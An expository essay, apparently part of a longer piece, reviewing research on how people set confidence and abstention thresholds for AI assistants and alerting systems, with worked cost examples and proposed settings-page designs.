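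Small misses are cheap because they change the decision only on questions where answering and abstaining are worth nearly the same. Suppose the assistant's confidences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the user sets the threshold a distance *d* from the right one. She then gets the wrong decision on a share *d* of the questions, and each of those loses (1 + L)*d*/2 on average. Her loss per question is:

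(1 + L)*d*²/2

Doubling the error in a threshold quadruples the loss. With a penalty of 3, a threshold that is off by 10 percentage points lowers the score by 0.2 points over ten questions, and one that is off by 20 percentage points lowers it by 0.8.

Setting the threshold too low can lose far more points than setting it too high. An assistant that never answers scores zero, so too high a threshold can lose only the points the assistant would have earned by answering. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, an assistant that answered all ten questions would score −29.0.

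This comparison assumes that a right answer is worth the same to everyone. If it isn't, too much caution can be the more expensive mistake. Suppose a right answer is worth £9 to one person and £1 to another, and a wrong answer costs each of them £9, so their penalties are 1 and 9. The first person loses £24.30 if she sets her threshold at 90 per cent instead of 50, while the second loses £6.50 if she sets hers at 50 instead of 90.

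A user can therefore afford to be imprecise, provided she ends up in the right part of the scale.

### Setting an alarm when the costs are known

Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010), in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, tested whether people who are told the costs can use them to set a threshold. In the experiment, 72 engineering students played quality inspectors in a simulated factory. A sensor measured each product, and a red or green light marked it as faulty or intact. Each student chose the sensor reading that triggered the red light.

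The screen showed what share of products were faulty, either 15 or 85 per cent, and how many points students would lose for each kind of mistake. In some batches, they lost 120 points for passing a faulty product and 50 for rejecting an intact one, while in others these penalties were swapped. Students could move the threshold after every ten products, and they earned more money for a better score.

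Swapping the two costs should have moved the threshold by about 1.7 units on the experiment's logarithmic scale. On average, the students moved it in the right direction but by less than 0.5 units, only about a quarter of the required change. Practice did not help them weigh the costs more accurately. Similar experiments have often found that people adjust too little.

If users under-reacted to the same degree when setting an assistant's threshold, the effect could be serious. Someone who started from 50 per cent and faced a penalty of 9 would raise the threshold only to about 64 per cent instead of 90. In the ten-question example, she would lose 3.0 points instead of gaining 0.5. The starting point is an assumption, so these figures only illustrate how large the effect might be.

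Botzer and colleagues ran a second experiment with 57 students and afterwards asked how they had chosen their settings. A common strategy was to aim for about 95 per cent certainty about one kind of event and about 85 per cent about the other. The average settings in both experiments roughly matched this strategy, often with little regard to the costs. All the students had taken statistics courses, where 5 per cent is a customary limit for error, although none mentioned this as a reason.

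Asking for 95 per cent out of habit would suit few of the people in the earlier examples. That threshold is far too strict for the quiz player, whose threshold is zero, and too strict for the office worker with the customs form, who needs about 79 per cent. It is too lax for the plaque buyer.

The best threshold for an alarm depends on how common faults are and on how bad a missed fault is compared with a false alarm. The students adjusted well to the frequency of faults when the screen gave them suitable information. The best abstention threshold, by contrast, depends only on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, because a calibrated confidence already allows for how hard the question is. Users of an assistant would therefore mainly have to weigh one bad outcome against another, which the students did badly.

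Botzer and colleagues describe a more reassuring result from a 1998 experiment by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen. People who set their own warning thresholds did nearly as well as people whose thresholds a computer set to the best value, even though they moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30 per cent of the time. That could happen if most of those errors were small.

### Preferring a setting that works less well

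People may also fail to notice which threshold serves them better. In *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021), 47 people corrected spelling mistakes with a simulated spell-checker. Its more sensitive setting caught more mistakes but also flagged more correct words. Which setting helped more depended on both the person's ability and the difficulty of the passage. For example, the sensitive setting cut the better spellers' errors by 30 per cent on the easier passages.

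Participants were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting with which they had made fewer errors. With only 47 people, the experiment could have missed a modest tendency to do so. But the participants had used both settings, which is more experience than most users would have when first choosing one.

Giving people control can please them without improving their results. Botzer and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes, in which users of forecasting software were more satisfied when they could change its settings. Their forecasts were no more accurate overall, because some users picked worse models. But the users who picked accurate models did better than people who were given the same models without a choice.

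In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tested a slider that let users choose how readily an email assistant highlighted sentences as meeting requests. They set the assistant to be right only half the time, while people expected 75 per cent on average. In two studies, of 150 and 400 people, they compared the slider with a notice of the assistant's accuracy and with examples of how the assistant worked.

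The three aids raised satisfaction and acceptance when the assistant was tuned to avoid false highlights. Those measures reflect how people felt about the assistant, so they don't show whether people had put the slider in the right place.

Kocielnik and colleagues also found that, contrary to their prediction, people accepted false highlights more readily than missed requests. They suggest that false highlights were easier to recover from. A user can ignore a false highlight, but has to enter the meeting by hand after a missed request. If people judge an abstaining assistant the same way, they may tolerate wrong answers that are easy to undo. That would be sensible as long as they notice the wrong answers.

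People often will not notice when a threshold doesn't suit their needs. Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, identify two obstacles to setting an alarm well. People struggle to work out the right setting, especially because they react strongly to false alarms, and they struggle to collect the information they need.

Users notice and are annoyed when an assistant abstains, but they may not notice a wrong answer for months, so experience could lead them to set the threshold too low.

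Users learn an assistant's error rate only slowly by checking its answers. If an assistant is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a user who checks 20 answers has a 36 per cent chance of finding no mistakes. If it were wrong twice as often, the chance would still be 12 per cent. She learns even less about the answers that the assistant withheld, unless she can see and check those too.

### How sure exam candidates want to be

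Exams that deduct marks for wrong answers require candidates to apply a confidence threshold when deciding whether to answer. *To Guess or Not to Guess* analyses the traditional deduction, under which a random guess scores the same on average as a blank. With four options, the threshold is 25 per cent. Candidates who pick the option they think most likely therefore never lower their expected score by answering, yet the instructions in such exams typically discourage guessing.

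According to *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993), it is hard to write good instructions for candidates who are not fully rational or who have goals other than maximising their expected score. Even advice to answer when partly sure is problematic, although it generally helps. The paper favours counting only right answers, because scores then depend less on candidates' motives and on how well they judge their own uncertainty.

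An assistant's user faces a harder choice than those candidates, who can always safely answer everything. A threshold of 75 per cent is useful to the user only if the assistant sometimes abstains.

The closest match to choosing an abstention threshold comes from *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* (2002). In three experiments, participants imagined taking a test and stated how certain they would need to be to answer a question. They tended to guess more when they expected a low grade, or when the scoring rule made the outcomes look like possible losses. The same pattern appeared in the last experiment, which used a task that resembled a real test.

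*Decision making under internal uncertainty* reports a related effect on a general-knowledge test with 40 questions, six of which had no solution. People's willingness to answer differed between a scoring rule with only gains and one with only losses, even though answering every question was the best strategy under both.

Wording could therefore change the threshold a user chooses even when the consequences of mistakes and abstentions stay the same for her. A threshold of 75 per cent can be expressed by equivalent scoring schemes, including one that deducts 3 points for a mistake and one that awards 0.75 points for abstaining. The first emphasises losses, which might encourage her to take more risks than the second.

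Dislike of risk could have the opposite effect. *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* shows that penalising errors and rewarding omissions are equivalent only for risk-neutral people. In the example, a right answer scores 4 points more than a wrong one when mistakes lose 3 points, but only 1 point more when abstaining earns credit. A cautious person might want more certainty when the gap is larger. A designer would have to test the wording on users to learn which effect is stronger.

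### When an answer is already on the screen

Unlike exam candidates, who judge only their own knowledge, an assistant's user has a fluent answer in front of her. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how seeing such an answer affects whether people themselves abstain. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer.

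The researchers chose questions that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so following its advice was usually a mistake, though participants could not have known this in advance. In some conditions of the last three experiments, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. This payment scheme sets an error penalty of 1, so they should have answered only when they were more than 50 per cent sure.

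The table shows how often people declined to answer:

| Experiment | How the AI advice appeared | No money at stake: without AI, with AI | Money at stake: without AI, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, live | 36%, 6% | Not tested |
| 1b | On request, recorded | 44%, 3% | Not tested |
| 2 | On request, recorded | 17%, 1% | 21%, 2% |
| 3 | On request, recorded | 32%, 2% | 41%, 8% |
| 4 | Automatically | 35%, 1% | 39%, 7% |

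In the third experiment, the researchers repeated the payment rule beside every question, but people with access to AI still declined only 8 per cent of the questions. About 17 per cent of their answers were right, far below the 50 per cent at which answering broke even. People without AI came much closer, at about 46 per cent. The expected loss was about 6 cents a question with AI and half a cent without it.

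AI advice also made people more confident. In the second experiment, when no money was at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for those with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people would abstain so rarely if the AI were usually right. Answering more often could be sensible in that case. Their participants also faced very small losses and were deciding whether to answer, not setting a threshold for the AI. The results still suggest that people who judge a threshold by the answers the AI gives under it may require too little certainty, because seeing an answer makes them feel more certain.

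When advice was available on request in the third experiment, people asked for it on an average of 5.3 of the six questions when no money was at stake and 4.5 when money was at stake. A "show it anyway" button alone is therefore unlikely to keep many people from looking at a withheld answer. The button in the experiment had no confidence score or warning, but a product could add both.

### What people take confidence to mean

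A confidence score helps only if people understand it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American AI users, who interpreted confidence percentages in several ways. Some took the number as the probability that the response was right. Others thought it was the share of the response that was accurate, or the share based on the cited source. One believed high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

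People who interpret confidence percentages differently would choose different thresholds. A user who thinks 85 per cent confidence means that 85 per cent of a reply is accurate may set the threshold at 85 and expect a few wrong details. But the figure usually means the chance that the answer is correct, so she would get some replies whose main claim is false. Someone who thinks the AI has already verified the answer may see no reason to check it.

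One interviewee, asked about a drug, said of the confidence score, "I would want it to be 100%". If he set the threshold at 100 per cent, an assistant that admitted any doubt would never answer him. Eight interviews are too few to show how common such misunderstandings are.

Warren and colleagues also asked 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly how important it would be to know when a chatbot was not confident. The share who considered it important ranged from 79 per cent for health advice to 42 per cent for role-play and games, with legal matters at 77 per cent. People seem to recognise broadly where mistakes matter most, but this does not tell them what percentage to set as a threshold.

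An experiment with 5,151 people tested how confidence indicators affected their judgment of a chatbot's answer. Each person saw a screenshot of one answer, either right or wrong, about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer came with an indicator of high or low confidence, with sources alone, or with no indicator. Indicators that used percentages showed 85 per cent for high confidence and 30 per cent for low.

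Across the different ways of showing confidence, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence responses at 3.77 out of 5 on average and low-confidence ones at 3.62. Taken at face value, confidence levels of 85 and 30 per cent should lead to very different decisions. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, acting on an answer at 85 per cent gains 0.4 points on average, while acting on one at 30 per cent loses 1.8.

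Participants had some reason to discount the label, because they had never seen the chatbot before and could not know whether its confidence was reliable. The researchers had assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right. Participants also rated only a single screenshot and had nothing to lose. The experiment therefore does not show that people would ignore a score that had proved accurate over months of use.

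The study shows how hard it is to spot a wrong answer without a confidence score. Right responses received an average accuracy rating of 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, although the wrong medical response gave a starting dose five times too high. If users neither recognise mistakes nor pay much attention to confidence scores, withholding doubtful answers may protect them better than labelling those answers as doubtful.

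### Aids tested on people who set alarms

One way to help people choose a threshold is to show them the results of each setting. Botzer and colleagues tested two such displays on students, with a third group seeing neither. One display showed predictive values, which are the chance that a product was faulty when the light was red and the chance that it was intact when the light was green. The other showed the share of faulty products that would trigger the red light and the share of intact products that would trigger the green.

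Participants in both experiments scored best when they were shown predictive values. Their average loss per product was 8.7 points in the first experiment, compared with 11.8 with no display, and 7.5 in the second, compared with 12.8. The nearest equivalent for an AI assistant is answered accuracy, the share of the answers it gives that are correct.

But the same display made settings worse in one part of the second experiment, where missing a fault cost over five times as much as a false alarm. The best threshold there was −0.86 on the logarithmic scale. Students who saw predictive values set it at 0.39 on average, while those who saw the other display set it at −0.41. Botzer and colleagues think the students with predictive values found it hard to accept that a good setting could leave them only moderately certain.

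This weakness matters for an assistant because its threshold depends entirely on the consequences of answering wrongly and of not answering. If a settings page showed answered accuracy, a user drawn to 95 per cent would pick the 90 per cent threshold in the ten-question example. The assistant would then answer only one question, and with a penalty of 1 she would score 0.9 points instead of the 3.6 she could have had.

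Showing a user the abstention rate beside the error rate might make her reconsider her threshold, and showing the total harm from errors and abstentions at each setting should help more. But software that can calculate this total for every setting can also pick the setting with the lowest total, which leaves the user little to decide except how harmful each error or abstention is.

After every decision, the students saw whether they had been right and how many points they had gained or lost. With this feedback, their settings moved closer over the 40 products in a batch to those recommended by formal decision rules, including the one that maximises the expected score, but they still gave too little weight to the points they could lose.

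Users of an assistant would get much poorer feedback, since nobody marks the answers. An operator could check a random sample of answers, including withheld ones, and tell users how many mistakes the threshold had prevented and how many right answers it had withheld. Whether people would use such a report well is unknown. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, learning that a response was wrong lowered trust by 1.4 points on a five-point scale, while learning that it was right raised trust by only 0.5. One reported mistake might therefore make users too cautious.

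### Aids that remain proposals

The most promising change seems to be asking users how bad each outcome would be for them, instead of asking for a percentage. The students in the alarm experiments knew exactly how bad each outcome was and still set poor thresholds, so a large part of their problem was the calculation, which software can do. Botzer and colleagues recommend setting thresholds automatically from a formal rule whenever possible. They did not test a form that asks people for their own judgments of the outcomes, and nobody seems to have tested one with an assistant.

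Rough estimates would often be good enough. The plaque buyer's threshold is 99 per cent if recasting costs £400. If she thought it cost £200, the threshold would be 98 per cent, and at £800 it would be 99.5 per cent. If she picked 95 per cent because it sounded careful, she would be acting as if recasting cost only £80.

The office worker has less room for error in estimating how much time a wrong customs form wastes. If it wastes 60 minutes, her threshold is 79 per cent. An estimate of 30 minutes would lower it to about 63 per cent, and an estimate of 120 minutes would raise it to about 88 per cent.

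The form would need questions about abstentions as well as mistakes, since people may forget that "I don't know" also has drawbacks for them. These could cover what the user would do without an answer and how long that would take. The exam research suggests that describing the same outcomes as losses rather than gains could change people's replies, so a designer should try several wordings.

Warren and colleagues also suggest telling users what a confidence score represents and how the system calculated it. One of their interviewees proposed highlighting the doubtful parts of a response. If the operator has measured the assistant's accuracy at a given confidence level, a settings page could say, "Of 100 answers given at this confidence, about 80 are right." This wording makes clear that the score doesn't mean the assistant has already checked its answer, but nobody appears to have tested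 whether it helps people choose better thresholds.

An assistant could also learn a user's threshold from her choices, so that she doesn't have to pick a number. For a few weeks, it could show her every answer with its confidence. If she acts on answers with a confidence of 70 per cent or more and looks elsewhere when it is 60 per cent or less, her threshold is probably between the two.

Her choices may not reflect her interests. The participants who could consult AI answered far too readily even when mistakes cost them money, and a system that learned from them would have set a very low threshold. In the spell-checker experiment, people did not reliably prefer the setting with which they did better. Choices also depend on the task, so a threshold learned from a month of pub quizzes would be useless for a plaque.

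Learning from outcomes would avoid copying these mistakes. An operator that handles customs forms could record which parcels were returned and adjust the threshold for that kind of question. It would need results from many cases, including those where the assistant abstained as well as those where it answered. The plaque buyer asks about the bridge only once, so the assistant would do better to ask her what a new plaque costs.
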